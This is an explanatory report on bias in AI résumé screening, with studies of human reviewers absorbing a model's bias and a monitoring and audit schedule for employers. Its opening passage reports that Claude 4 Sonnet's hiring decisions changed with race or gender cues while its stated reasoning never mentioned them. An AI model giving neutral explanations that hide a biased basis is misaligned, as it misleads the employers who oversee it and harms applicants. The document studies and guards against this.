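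Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the signs of race or gender were changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's reasoning. A company should therefore not treat a neutral explanation as evidence of a neutral decision.

### People who learn a model's bias

A biased model can also change the people who use it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, *Nature Human Behaviour*, December 2024) reports a series of experiments on this effect.

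In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

Another 50 people then did the task with the model. They gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could change theirs. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they used the model and 61.4% of the time in the last of six rounds with it. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer for the same group of faces, so they had learned its bias and not just copied its answer.

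People who saw other people's answers instead of the model's showed no significant increase in bias. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who disagreed with the model. Part of the difference came from the label, since participants' bias still increased, but by less, when the researchers said that the model's answers came from a person.

The model exaggerated the original bias because the training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If nothing in the picture predicts the label, the model is most accurate when it always gives the more common answer. At the résumé company, inconsistent scoring can turn a slight bias among recruiters into a large one in the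 model.

In a third experiment, participants saw six faces at a time, of White, Asian and Black men and women, and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers generated by the image model Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. The share of choices going to White men rose from 32% to 38%. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28% to 27%. The experiments do not show how long such changes last.

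Accurate models can improve people's own judgment. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm made smaller errors in their own estimates, while those who worked with a biased one became more biased. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally. Asking recruiters whether the screener affects them is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

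### Human review as a safeguard

Many companies rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people and 1,526 screening decisions. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, included to check that participants were paying attention. The researchers invented the AI recommendations to control their bias. Participants had to choose more people from one group than the other, and the table shows how often they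 chose more White candidates for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants who chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

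Participants showed no significant preference on their own, but they reproduced the system's moderate bias almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Having a low opinion of the system did little to prevent this. Among people who rated its recommendations as poor, the chance of choosing more White candidates for these jobs still fell by 45 percentage points when the system recommended only candidates from the other group.

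The study's design probably overstates how readily recruiters would follow a recommendation. The candidates were equally good, so following the recommendation never meant choosing a worse one, and participants had no stake in the result. Many had little or no experience of hiring. But borderline applicants in real hiring are also often about equally good, and bias does the most harm in those close decisions.

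Participants who took an IAT before screening made less stereotyped choices, by about 13 percentage points in some comparisons. None of those comparisons was statistically significant on its own, and participants' IAT scores did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, the test may have worked as a reminder.

A company should therefore count human review as a correction for bias only if it has measured that the review reduces bias. If reviewers approve 95% of the screener's recommendations, the screener may be right, or the reviewers may be following it. Having reviewers record their own judgement first keeps them from copying the screener directly, but it does not prevent them from gradually learning its bias, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's study even though they also answered first.

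The company can measure the recommendation's influence on reviewers by hiding it on a random tenth of applications, the same check as for suggested labels. Reviewers may already have absorbed the screener's bias by the time of this check, so the company should also record their decisions for a few weeks before it introduces the screener. Any later model should be trained only on decisions that reviewers made without a recommendation, because otherwise it will learn partly from the old model's bias.

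Companies have good reasons to keep people involved in hiring, and Wilson and colleagues do not recommend removing them. A reviewer can notice that the software has misread a document, hear an appeal and take responsibility for a decision. But the company still has to reduce the bias in the model itself.

### Monitoring after release

According to *BiasLab* (2026), New York City prohibits employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias and the results are public. A single audit provides little information about the tool after an update, because a new model or even a new paragraph about company culture can change the result.

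For each application, the company should log:

- the version of the model, the full prompt and the settings, including whether reasoning was on
- the screener's score and recommendation
- whether the reviewer saw the recommendation, what they thought before seeing it, and the final decision

It should keep any data on applicants' groups separately, within the legal limits described earlier. None of these studies tested a schedule, so the one below is a matter of judgement.

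| When | What to check | What should prompt action |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Average shift in the screener's log odds when software swaps the group terms in recent applications | A clear change from the level at release |
| Every three months, and before any change to the model, prompt or settings | Name swaps on at least 1,140 applications | A gap larger than the margin of error |
| Every three months | Reviewers' decisions with and without the recommendation | A wider gap between groups when they see it |
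| Every year | Blind relabelling of a random sample of rejected applications | More overlooked applicants in one group |

Matton and colleagues use the weekly measure to judge how strongly a model relies on group membership. It needs no labels, so the company can calculate it on live applications. If the screener gives an application a 60% chance with one name and 58% with another, the shift is log(0.60 / 0.40) − log(0.58 / 0.42), or 0.08. A shift that small may not change any decisions, so the weekly check is only an early warning. It also requires the model's probabilities, which some suppliers do not provide.

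The margin of error on the name-swap gap is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,140 pairs, if swapping names changes the same share of answers as in Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo. Four tests a year would produce at least one false alarm in about 19% of years even if the screener had no bias. The company should repeat a positive test on new applications before it changes the model. If the gap in the first test is above 2 points, the company should also stop rejecting people on the screener's recommendation until it has the second result.

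If the second test confirms the gap, the company can return to the last version of the screener that passed, or average the scores over swapped versions of each application while it looks for the cause. It should also use the log to find everyone rejected since the screener last passed a test, and have reviewers judge those applications again without seeing the screener's scores.
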